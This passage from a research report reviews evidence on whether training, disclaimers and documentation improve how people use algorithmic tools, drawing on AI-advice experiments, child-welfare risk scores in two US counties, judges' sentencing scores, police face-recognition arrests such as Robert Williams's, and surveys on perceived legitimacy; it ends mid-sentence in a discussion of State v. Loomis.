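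As the title indicates, the warning did not change how students responded to the advice. The experiment is useful evidence about whether such warnings affect behaviour, but it could not have shown whether they improve decisions. The researchers had deliberately made every case ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so a student who switched was not necessarily making a mistake.

A disclaimer can affect how people use a system's advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people used a language model's advice to answer law-school admission questions and estimate quantities. A control group saw ordinary advice, while other groups saw a disclaimer about relying on the model, highlighting where the model was uncertain, or advice that left the answer implicit. On the estimation task, the disclaimer and the highlighting each reduced how many people adopted the model's number almost unchanged.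 Adopting a number less often is an improvement only if the number is wrong, so the experiment also measured appropriate reliance, using the two measures from the beginning of this report. The paper cautions that an intervention that works on one task may not work on another.

These two results are hard to compare. The medical students saw an argument for a particular diagnosis, and the warning next to it gave no reason to doubt that argument. People in the estimation task could also move part of the way towards the model's number, while the students had to either keep their diagnosis or change it.

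Researchers also define success differently. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies of AI errors by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. A disclaimer could make users more sceptical without leading them to check anything, and users could check an answer and still accept it. In the spacecraft simulator, for example, some students followed a diagnosis even after opening the information that refuted it. A survey that finds users more aware of mistakes after reading a disclaimer has measured only scepticism.

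Chatbots have been dropping their warnings about medical advice. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that put 500 health questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 by OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers. Only about 1% of the 2025 models' answers included a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The researchers did not count suggestions to see a doctor. If such statements work no better than the one shown to the medical students, dropping them may have changed few decisions. But an organisation that relies on a supplier's disclaimer as a safeguard should check that it still appears.

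### People who choose or review systems

Some readers of documentation build, choose or approve systems rather than handle cases, and they usually have more than ten minutes to read it. Boyd (2021) and Crisan and colleagues (2022), both described in the theory section, studied such readers and found that documentation helped them only to a limited extent. Crisan and colleagues also explored making model cards interactive.

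Two experiments from 2025 tested whether better-designed documents would help these readers more. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides et al., 2025) compared a full impact assessment report with a short card covering the same kind of content: the system's purpose and legal risk level, its benefits, its risks with possible remedies, and where to report problems. The 235 participants were AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public. Each read one of the two documents and wrote an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

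This is good evidence for short documents, and the task resembles a compliance officer's work. But a well-argued email can still recommend the wrong system. The experiment also compared a short document only with a long one, so it cannot show how much either helps compared with no document. Bogucka and colleagues describe a study by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found longer model cards harder to understand, but the short version slightly lowered their trust in the AI. Whether lower trust is good for a purchaser depends on whether the AI deserves to be trusted.

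In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) changed the content as well as the design. They began with about 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face and found that only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those had copied their text from a set of 2,672 cards. Their software searches that set and 649 reports of real incidents for risks relevant to a given model. It then drafts a report that ranks the risks, links them to particular uses and suggests remedies.

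They tested the reports in two studies:

- Fifty developers considered a model for use in hiring, and 74% preferred the new report to an ordinary model card.
- In the larger study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models for a task in the media industry. With the new reports, all three groups gave better arguments for their choices and decided more cautiously.

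The second result is more informative than the first, because people may prefer a document that doesn't improve their decisions. But greater caution doesn't necessarily make decisions more accurate, since a purchaser who became more cautious about every model would sometimes reject one that would have helped. Where two models are similar, there may also be no right choice to judge accuracy against. A stronger test would give purchasers two tools, one of them known to perform badly on the cases they had described, and count how many chose the other.

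Such a test matters because a manager can protect every family at once by rejecting a bad tool, whereas caseworkers have to heed an on-screen warning in each family's case.

### Comparing messages by timing and specificity

The messages in these experiments differ in how precisely they identify a weakness and in when the user sees them. A general disclaimer applies to every answer, a subgroup note to one kind of case, and a case signal to the recommendation on the screen. The table shows which types researchers have compared directly.

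| Message tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | No disclaimer | No change in medical students' response to advice; fewer people adopted the AI's estimates almost unchanged |
| General accuracy figure | A different figure, or none | People relied more on the AI when the figure was high |
| General figure and subgroup notes | General figure alone | No significant overall difference; better results in one of six weak groups |
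| General figure and case signal | Neither | 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning |
| Highlighting of uncertain parts of an answer | General disclaimer, and ordinary advice | Like the disclaimer, made people less likely to adopt the AI's estimates almost unchanged |

None of these experiments compared a subgroup note with a case signal using the same users and cases, so the table does not establish that more specific messages work better. The case signal has the clearest gain in accuracy, and the disclaimer has the least evidence of benefit. But the signal was tested on physicians who received advice that was wrong half the time, and the subgroup notes on crowd workers, with about 25 people per group. With groups that small, a 7.6-point gain from the notes in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment would probably not have been significant.

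The effect of timing is even less certain. The subgroup notes and the traffic light both appeared with the case, so we can't tell from their success whether the timing mattered. Mozannar and colleagues came closest to testing this. All their participants read a short document beforehand, and some then also saw recommendations on the screen. Without lessons, those recommendations made no significant difference, but a plain note about a well-understood weakness might work better than software-generated rules.

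The simplest comparison, and the one that would matter most to the child-protection agency, is between two ways of showing caseworkers the warning about recently moved families. Some caseworkers would read it in a document, as they do now, and others would see the same sentence beside the score whenever a family's file showed a recent move. Because the wording would be identical, any difference in their decisions would come from when they saw the warning and from no longer having to recognise which families it applied to. The agency could run this experiment on old files with known outcomes, and add a third group with no warning to find out whether the document affects decisions at all.

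A case signal would be harder for the agency to build than a subgroup note, which needs only a test of the tool on recently moved families and a field in the file that identifies them. Several language models can read a written description of a patient and assess a diagnosis. There is no obvious way to get a similar second opinion on a risk score calculated from administrative records, and other models trained on the same records would probably fail on the same cases.

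## Systems in use: child welfare, courts and police

Researchers running an experiment make sure that participants take the course or see the warning, but at work the organisation may never give the training, or staff may not use what they learned. Staff may also understand a system's limits but have too little time to act on them, or managers may press them to follow the system anyway.

### Self-taught screeners in Allegheny County

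Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a tool much like the one in the running example. When someone reports a child to the county's maltreatment hotline, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses administrative records to calculate a score from 1 to 20. A call screener considers the score and the caller's account, then recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision.

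Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. The tool had been in use for about five years, but most of them knew very little about how it worked. They remembered some basic training, years earlier, on how to run it and view the score. Few recalled being told which facts about a family the tool used or how much each one counted.

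The county had published detailed documentation on its website, but it told agency staff little about the model because the designers and administrators worried that screeners who understood it would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

Staff therefore taught themselves. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool, discussed surprising scores with colleagues, and sometimes ran the tool with and without a particular family member to compare the scores. Many of the beliefs they formed were right, but some were wrong or out of date.

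| What some staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Earlier reports about a family raise the score | Correct |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people on a report means a higher score | Correct for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered the score |
| The current allegation has no effect | Wrong since 2018, when the county added broad categories of allegation |
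| Public welfare records raise the score | Wrong since November 2018, when the county removed them |

These beliefs affected decisions. In one case, staff attributed a high score to the records of a father who they knew was in jail and had no contact with the child. They overrode the score, which was sensible if they were right about the cause. But a screener who thinks a large number of children has inflated a score may dismiss one that is, if anything, too low.

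Staff also described pressure to follow the tool. If the predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, an investigation was "mandatory" unless a supervisor overrode the score and explained why in writing. Staff had attended or heard about monthly meetings on how often this happened. Some said they occasionally followed the tool against their own judgement to avoid being accused of not using it. Others had stopped sending feedback about doubtful scores because the replies only explained why the score was right.

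A researcher observed an effect of the score that an interview alone would have missed. One screener said that the score had never changed their recommendation, but then, while the researcher was watching, changed a recommendation to "investigate" because the score was high, although it was below the mandatory level.

Allegheny had not taught staff about the tool's limits, and staff who had worked out some of those limits did not always feel free to act on what they knew. The study cannot show how common either problem was elsewhere, since it covered 13 people in one office and only 21 observed decisions with the tool. It also did not assess whether the decisions were right.

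### Scores that a fault had made wrong

A software fault in the same tool let researchers study how staff responded to wrong scores. For some time after the launch, the software retrieved zeros in place of some of a family's records, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most pairs of scores were equal or close, but some differed greatly.

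Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since the county later provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were less successful when the fault exaggerated the risk. They overrode 43% of the labels that wrongly marked an investigation as mandatory, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. They apparently noticed some of the errors, but still investigated more than half of the families with a mistaken label.

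No limitation statement could have warned staff about this fault, because nobody knew about it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff coped because they could still see the original records, had heard the call, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. This suggests that training in the job itself is valuable. It also raises a concern about newer staff, because four of the nine screeners Kawakami and colleagues later interviewed had never done the job without the tool.

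Alternatively, staff may have ignored the displayed score. They could read most of the records that the correct score summarised, so they would have investigated more of the families whose risk the displayed score understated, even without detecting any error.

Staff paid some attention to the tool. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score made an investigation mandatory, up from 58% of equivalent cases before. But the rate was about the same even when the fault had made the displayed score low, so the displayed score cannot explain the whole increase. The launch may also have encouraged staff to read the records more carefully.

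### A three-hour course in Douglas County

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports to investigate, and all of them took a mandatory three-hour course on a new scoring tool. They learned that the score was based on historical child welfare and public benefits data, that it did not take the current report into account, and that they did not have to act on it.

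*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the risk score. Those teams discussed a report and reached an initial view before looking at the score, which they were supposed to factor into their decision.

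The course had not taught caseworkers in any detail how the tool worked. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials, and others did not know which records the tool used or what the scores meant. Their screens also showed the chance that a child with a given score would be removed from home within two years, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. The teams discussed the scores but never mentioned these percentages.

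Without the percentages, mid-scale scores meant little to the teams. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and another described such scores as useless. Teams paid more attention to very high and very low scores, and readily accepted any score that agreed with their initial view.

When the score differed from their own judgment, they usually explained it away by saying that the tool gave too much weight to the past or to alcohol, or that it lacked context. One team decided not to investigate a report with a score of 19 because the family's problems "are from the past" and the agency had already looked into them. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

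The limitation that teams cited was often real, but it did not help them decide which scores to reject. Every report contains new information that the tool has not used, so "the score ignores the current report" is equally true of every case, and a team can use it to dismiss any score it dislikes. Some explanations were also wrong. One caseworker thought a score was probably low because the family's history contained only a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records.

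It is unclear whether ignoring the scores did harm, because nobody knows which decisions were right. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the scores and the decisions, but their estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with the odds of an investigation rising by about 80% over ten points on the scale. In the larger trial, caseworkers who could see the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

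The two counties used similar scores in different ways. Allegheny's screeners saw the score before making a recommendation, and rejecting a high one took extra work. Douglas County's teams committed to a view first and could then dismiss the score in a sentence. Asking people to decide first, as some researchers recommend for physicians, may protect them from bad advice but also make them less willing to accept good advice. This difference in procedure probably matters more than the three-hour course, though the counties also differ in other ways.

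### Judges who can disregard the score

Judges have more authority than screeners to depart from a score, and may have good reasons for doing so that are unrelated to its accuracy. In 2002, Virginia began giving judges statewide a risk score for certain drug and property offenders, mainly to help them identify people who could safely avoid prison.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the effects of giving judges risk scores at sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

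Part of the reason was a conflict of aims. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises the score, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who gives a short sentence to a 19-year-old with a high score may fully understand the score. A written warning about a tool's accuracy, such as the one Wisconsin's Supreme Court required in *State v. Loomis* (2016), does not resolve this conflict.

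In a survey of Virginia judges by Monahan, Metz and Garrett (2018), a strong majority agreed that sentencing should take account of the risk of reoffending, but a strong majority also considered the local alternatives to prison inadequate at best. This is another obstacle to using risk scores, because a judge can do little with a low score if there is no treatment programme to send the defendant to.

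Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new risk tool. She attributes this partly to problems with how information about the tool reached them, and also to local customs and to changes the state's sentencing commission had made to the tool. Better training alone might therefore not have been enough.

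Stevenson and Doleac estimated the effect of giving judges scores. They did not compare trained judges with untrained ones, so their results cannot show whether training contributed to the initial change in sentences or whether a lack of it contributed to the later decline in use.

Overriding a score also doesn't always improve the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention. In Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. For violent offences, they were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly low.

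### Face searches without required training

Police use face recognition to try to identify unknown suspects. An investigator submits an image of the suspect, called a probe photo, and the software returns similar faces from a database. These are only possible matches, so the investigator has to work out whether any of them is the suspect.

In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how seven law enforcement agencies used facial recognition services. According to GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology*, six of them ran about 63,000 searches between October 2019 and March 2022, about 60,000 of them without requiring any training in facial recognition. At three agencies, staff had signed up for free trials and were using the technology without headquarters knowing, so headquarters could not train them to use it.

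The FBI recommended a 24-hour course to some of its staff. Only 10 of the 196 staff who had accessed one service, Clearview AI, had completed training. Yet officials had told the FBI's AI Ethics Council that training was mandatory for the unit whose use of Clearview it was reviewing, and the council found this use ethical partly on that basis. The promise of training had helped justify the system before the training was in place, which is the kind of false reassurance Green warns about.

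Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), part of the immigration enforcement agency ICE, began requiring training in March 2021. GAO checked HSI's records for the following year.

| HSI staff who used Clearview AI | Number of staff | Searches | Searches per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the training first | 91 | 2,120 | 23 |
| Did not complete the training first | 15 | 569 | 38 |

An official was supposed to check that staff had completed the training before giving them access, but nobody checked afterwards whether this safeguard worked. The US Marshals Service solved the problem more simply by cutting its active accounts from 103 to three and having three trained people run searches for everyone else.

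Agencies have since acted on all of GAO's recommendations about training. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), a page the office keeps up to date, records that the FBI made training mandatory in December 2023 and that HSI introduced an annual check in June 2024. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire and created a course for anyone who plans to use another. Three privacy recommendations remained open when GAO last updated them, two in January 2026 and one in June 2025. The training changes make staff more likely to attend a course, but GAO did not test whether the courses make them better at judging matches.

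The rules have also become harder for outsiders to see. In February 2025, the Department of Homeland Security removed its face recognition directive from its website, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* (2025). The directive said that face recognition should not be the sole basis for civil enforcement. The department described the removal as routine maintenance, not a change of policy, but Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* reports that the removal left lawmakers unsure what training the department requires. By February 2026, immigration agents were scanning faces with an app that draws on more than 1.2 billion images, as Bloomberg News reported in *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). GAO's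 findings concern commercial and nonprofit services used in criminal investigations, so they do not show how well agents using this app are trained.

### Whether face-comparison courses work

Even if everyone attended, a short course might not make them more accurate. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019), Towler and colleagues reviewed the content of 11 courses for professionals and tested four. Before and after the training, they measured how accurately 152 novices and 236 specialist trainees could tell whether two photos showed the same person.

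The one-hour and half-day courses did not improve accuracy, although 93% of trainees believed they had got better. A three-day course in comparing faces feature by feature improved accuracy slightly, but not on every test. Towler and colleagues advise agencies to look for other ways to improve accuracy.

Despite these results, a short course could still teach a police investigator that a match is only a lead, or that a blurred photo makes errors more likely. HSI's course covers such matters. But an agency should not assume that staff who have taken it can look at two faces and catch the software's mistakes.

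### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop. The Michigan State Police had used facial recognition to search for a face from the shop's security video, and had sent Detroit a report with Williams's photo. The report carried a warning in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification or grounds for arrest.

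Police then put Williams's photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him. She had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft.

The warning was clear and appeared on the document that investigators used. They took the further step it implied, a lineup, before the arrest. But the lineup was not an independent check, because the software had picked Williams for looking like the man in the video, and someone comparing his photo with the same video was likely to make the same mistake. Police could learn from the warning what a match did not prove, but not what other evidence they needed.

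Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time and had not trained its officers in the dangers of misusing it, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, an account by the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that represented Williams. In June 2024, the city settled the case without admitting liability. It agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024).

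The settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), adds training but does not depend on it. Its main rules are about evidence:

- Police may not make an arrest or request a warrant on the basis of a match alone, or a match plus a lineup. They need additional, independent and reliable evidence.
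- They may not hold a lineup based on a match alone, and the lineup may not include the photo that the software found.
- Two supervisors must approve a request for a warrant.
- If prosecutors bring charges, police must give them the face recognition reports.

Police may now use face recognition only to investigate serious violent crimes and home invasions, so a shoplifting case such as Williams's would not qualify.

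The warning on each report is also more useful than the old one. It explains that errors increase as the quality of the probe photo decreases, and that any match is false if the real suspect has no photo in the database. The accompanying forms must list any problems with the probe photo, such as low light or a partly hidden face, and give the number of other photos of the matched person in the database. If there were five other photos of Williams and the software returned none of them as a likely match, an investigator would have a reason to doubt the one it did return.

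According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), all officers must learn the new policies, and investigators who use face recognition must receive more detailed training on its risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. Analysts must reject a search request from anyone who does not confirm that they have completed the training. Officers would also need independent evidence and two signatures, even if they remembered nothing from the training.

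### Later wrongful arrests

Other police forces have continued to arrest the wrong people. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Most information about the recent cases comes from lawsuits that courts have not yet decided.

Police arrested Robert Dillon, a Florida man, in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a restaurant some 300 miles from his home. Facial recognition software had reported a match with "93 percent confidence", according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). The images used for the search were photos an officer had taken of a screen with his phone. Police had checked licence-plate readers and found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the town. The lawsuit alleges that they never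 asked the restaurant for the suspect's order and payment records.

A score like the 93% in Dillon's case is the software's measure of how similar two faces are, as the ACLU and the Innocence Project explained in a brief for another case. An investigator could easily have mistaken it for the probability that Dillon was the man in the video. A short course could correct this misunderstanding, but an investigator would not need to understand the score to see the value of the payment records.

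That other case began in September 2023 at a casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino's facial recognition system matched a visitor, Jason Killinger, with a man it had banned, and a police officer arrested Killinger even though he was carrying a driver's licence in his own name. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer had phoned his supervisor, who told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could establish who Killinger was. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

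Reno's police had no policy on facial recognition, and the city's liability now depends largely on its failure to train officers, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. Lack of knowledge was not the only problem. A detective who reviewed the video evidence saw that Killinger and the banned man were different people, and court records show she was ordered not to write a report concluding that the arrest was wrongful. A former casino guard testified that up to half of the alerts on his shifts were false and that staff joked about it, while under constant pressure to make arrests. The casino's security director put the false alerts at about 10%.

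In another case, police seem not to have followed a rule they already had. Alain Vizcay Osorio was jailed in Kentucky after police matched his face to that of a check fraud suspect. He states in his complaint that the department's policy already treated matches as leads only. In November 2026, a federal judge allowed the suit to proceed, ruling that police may not arrest someone based on an uncorroborated match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

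Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent six months in jail after a false facial recognition match linked her to bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Biometric Update reported in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail* that her complaint points out that vendors tell police in their disclaimers to corroborate matches, and that the state and the West Fargo police forbid officers to rely on a match alone. West Fargo held the software licence, but the detective she is suing works for the neighbouring city of Fargo. When one force runs searches for another, the warnings and training may reach only the force that has the software. To address this, Detroit requires outside agencies to acknowledge in writing that a match is not an identification, but Williams's case shows that this may achieve little without a rule on evidence.

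### Why observation rarely isolates the effect of training

Comparing staff who took a course with staff who did not is an unreliable way to judge the course, because the two groups usually differ in other ways. At HSI, untrained staff ran about 38 searches each, and trained staff about 23. If the untrained staff had made fewer mistakes per search, the reason might have been their extra practice. A higher error rate might have come from carelessness, which could also explain why some of them skipped the course.

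Comparing an organisation before and after a course has a different weakness, because organisations usually make other changes at the same time. Detroit introduced its training together with new rules on evidence, lineups, supervision and disclosure, so if wrongful arrests stop, the evidence rules could explain all of the improvement. In Douglas County, as in the Pakistani trials with physicians, everyone took the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

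Errors that come to light are also a poor measure. Dillon could show that he had been at work, but someone without an alibi might plead guilty and never be counted. No one files a lawsuit when a warning leads an investigator to drop a false lead. Suppose two police forces would each make ten wrongful arrests without training, training prevents five of them in one force, and one wrongful arrest in five becomes public. The public would hear of one case in the trained force and two in the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

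An organisation that cannot train everyone at once could learn much more by choosing at random which offices to train first. It could then subtract the change in the untrained offices from the change in the trained ones, as Liang and colleagues did with downloads in their model card experiment.

For police, a practical measure would be the share of face-match arrests with independent evidence on file. The settlement already required Detroit to look for such evidence when it audited past cases. In an invented example, new rules take effect everywhere at the same time as the course, and they alone raise the share from 60% to 75% in offices still waiting for training. In the trained offices, the share rises from 60% to 85%. A simple before-and-after comparison of the trained offices would put the course's effect at 25 percentage points, when it was actually 10.

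## Whether training and documentation make outcomes more legitimate

Even if training and documentation prevent few mistakes, they can matter to the people a decision affects. A family under investigation may want to know whether the caseworker understood the system's score, the reasons for the decision, and how to challenge it.

### What an agency owes the people it decides about

An agency with power over a family owes it reasons, a competent decision-maker and a way to contest the result. Onboarding could help with the first two, since a caseworker who does not know what a score of 8 means cannot honestly explain its part in the decision. A limitation statement could help with the third. For example, a parent who learns that scores are unreliable for families who moved recently can cite their own move to contest the result.

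Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, describe an early proposal of this kind. In 2007, the legal scholar Danielle Citron called for agencies to teach hearing officers that machines are fallible. She also called for audit trails, detailed explanations and published code. Hearing officers rule on disputes between people and agencies, so her proposal would train the person who hears the challenge as well as the person who uses the score.

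Another argument, from psychology, draws on Tom Tyler's studies of police and courts, which found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily if the process was fair and they had a chance to be heard. Researchers studying courts have since disputed how much process matters compared with outcome, because people who disagree with a ruling tend to see the court as less legitimate.

The argument that training and documentation add legitimacy because an agency owes them to families holds only if both safeguards work in practice. The caseworker must be competent, which a certificate of attendance does not prove, and the family must receive the statement of the system's limitations while they can still appeal.

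### How safeguards can protect a system from criticism

Green's objection that human oversight lends legitimacy to faulty tools also applies to training and documentation, since neither settles whether the agency should use a system at all. Suppose the child-protection tool raised a family's score because a parent had once sought treatment for depression. Many people would object to that however well the caseworkers understood it, and disclosing it in a document would not make it fair.

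Organisations also have reasons to prefer these safeguards. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, draw on a theory that regulated organisations often help shape what counts as compliance. Training and documentation are cheap, easy to demonstrate and unlikely to stop a project, so an agency that wanted to keep a questionable tool would probably offer them first.

This is an objection to using the safeguards to justify a system. An agency that has shown by other means that its tool improves decisions still has good reason to train its staff. But people who hear only about the training cannot tell whether the agency has shown that the tool improves decisions.

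### Public reactions to errors and oversight

Waldman and Martin tested how people judge government decisions when they know how often the decisions are wrong. They asked 294 American crowd workers to each rate 30 short descriptions of a computer program making a decision, such as which prisoners to release on parole or which health services a patient would receive. Participants read that a review had found between 10% and 50% of the decisions wrong. They also read that the organisation notified citizens about the program, hired a professional to oversee the decision, or did neither.

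Participants then used a slider from −100 to +100 to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. Each description combined an error rate with a type of oversight, so the two halves of this table cover the same ratings.

| What participants read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 10% of decisions wrong | 17.7 |
| 20% wrong | −0.1 |
| 30% wrong | −9.2 |
| 40% wrong | −19.7 |
| 50% wrong | −25.6 |
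| Neither notice nor oversight | −26.4 |
| Notice only | −3.9 |
| A professional oversees the decision | 8.9 |

Each additional ten percentage points in the disclosed error rate lowered the legitimacy rating by 10.8 points on average. The drop was larger, at 14.8 points, among 305 other people who rated the same kinds of decision made by humans. But every description included an error rate, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more trusting if they had read nothing about errors.

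With the error rate held constant, hiring a professional raised the rating by 11.1 points compared with notice alone, about as much as cutting the error rate by ten percentage points. The gain was about 34 points compared with neither notice nor oversight. On these figures, a program that was wrong 40% of the time but had an overseer would be rated about the same as one that was wrong 10% of the time and had neither safeguard.

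Participants therefore gave the organisation credit for oversight without evidence that it reduced mistakes. They may have had good reasons: a named professional, for example, can answer for the decision or might correct errors later. The 34-point gain is probably larger than real agencies would see, because participants in the comparison condition read that the organisation provided no notice or oversight, which few agencies would announce.

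Oversight made the most difference for the more serious decisions. Compared with notice alone, it added 19 points for parole, 17 for police patrols and 13 for health services, but had no significant effect for repairing potholes. Waldman and Martin had expected the opposite. If people respond to real agencies the same way, a promise of oversight reassures them most where ineffective oversight would do the most harm.

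### When firms offer an appeal

Martin and Waldman also studied firms, and there they got a different result for oversight. They ran nine surveys of 384 to 538 people each, in which a program chose someone's advertisements or music, removed videos, selected job applicants or settled insurance claims. Participants used the same slider. In one survey, participants read about a safeguard but not about how the decision turned out.

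| Safeguard | Rating compared with notice alone |
|---|---|
| Appeal to a review board | 4.5 points higher |
| Annual independent audit for bias | 3.0 points lower |
| A professional oversees the decision | 6.5 points lower |
| Impact assessment | 6.6 points lower |

The impact assessment is the safeguard most like documentation. Participants were told that the firm had done one but not what it found, and they rated the decision slightly less legitimate than when the firm only notified people that a program was involved. Martin and Waldman had expected the reverse. In another survey, which did include the outcome, the assessment still lowered legitimacy ratings by 4.6 points, while the appeal raised them by 8.3 points and oversight made no significant difference.

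It is unclear why oversight helped governments but not firms. People may trust a professional hired by a government more than one hired by a company. The government descriptions also included error rates, which gave the overseer an obvious job. Neither study tested these explanations, so an agency cannot assume that announcing a safeguard will increase trust.

Outcomes mattered more than most safeguards. A bad outcome, such as an unpaid insurance claim, lowered the average rating from 33.2 to −4.1. When people could appeal, the ratings were 35.8 for good outcomes and 17.9 for bad ones, so the gap was about half as large. These figures come from separate surveys of different people, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single survey.

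Offering an appeal did not make up for an unjust basis for the decision. When participants learned that a program had partly used race, even decisions with a good outcome averaged −34.2, and an appeal raised this only to −24.6. This somewhat eases the worry that people will accept any system with enough safeguards. But participants could condemn the use of race only because they knew about it. A public document that lists a system's inputs could give people outside the study the same opportunity, provided the organisation is honest about the inputs.

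In both studies, participants judged decisions about somebody else. A parent whose own child is affected may care much more about the outcome, or about the chance to be heard.

### Explanations and access

A family could also receive an explanation of the decision about its case, which is different from being able to inspect the system. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared the two in experiments about a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explanation had a stronger effect than access on how trustworthy people found the algorithm. Some of the effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker, but the results were inconsistent across the two scenarios.

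A model card on a website is closer to access, while a letter that names the records behind a high score is closer to explanation. The result therefore suggests that publishing documentation does less for trust than giving reasons. It also fits de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht's (2020) theoretical argument, which Waldman and Martin cite, that limited transparency could support perceived legitimacy if it focuses on justifying decisions.

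Access may also increase trust. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, records a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues as "mixed". Explanation and access both increased trust in the replication, whereas only explanation did in the original study.

More worryingly, people may respond more to a government's effort to explain than to what the explanation contains. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, built a mock version of a system the Dutch police use to give citizens recommendations. In the first of two representative surveys, 717 people saw either no explanation or one that covered the procedure, the rationale or both. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second survey, of 1,005 people, tested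 the effect of telling people how to get the result they wanted. The researchers suggest that trust may rise when people see a government trying to explain, whatever kind of explanation it gives.

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that merely believing an explanation was available gave people a false sense of understanding an algorithm, which could lead them to rely on it without good reason. A link to a tool's documentation could have this effect on parents who never click on it.

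None of these experiments varied whether staff had taken a training course. The argument that training raises perceived legitimacy therefore depends on the results for oversight, which differ in direction between governments and firms.

### The warning in *State v. Loomis*

Courts have had to decide whether a list of limitations can make the use of a score lawful. In 2013, Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending from a criminal file and an interview. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. He sentenced Loomis to six years in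 prison.

Loomis argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy because the company, Northpointe, kept its method secret. He also argued that the scores described a group rather than him as an individual, and that the program should not have taken his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers attached to his report and argue that the scores were wrong. It also held that the sentence could still be individual because judges were free to disagree with a score, and that using gender made predictions more accurate.

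The court attached conditions. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely live under supervision in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report to a judge that contains a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and should include five cautions:

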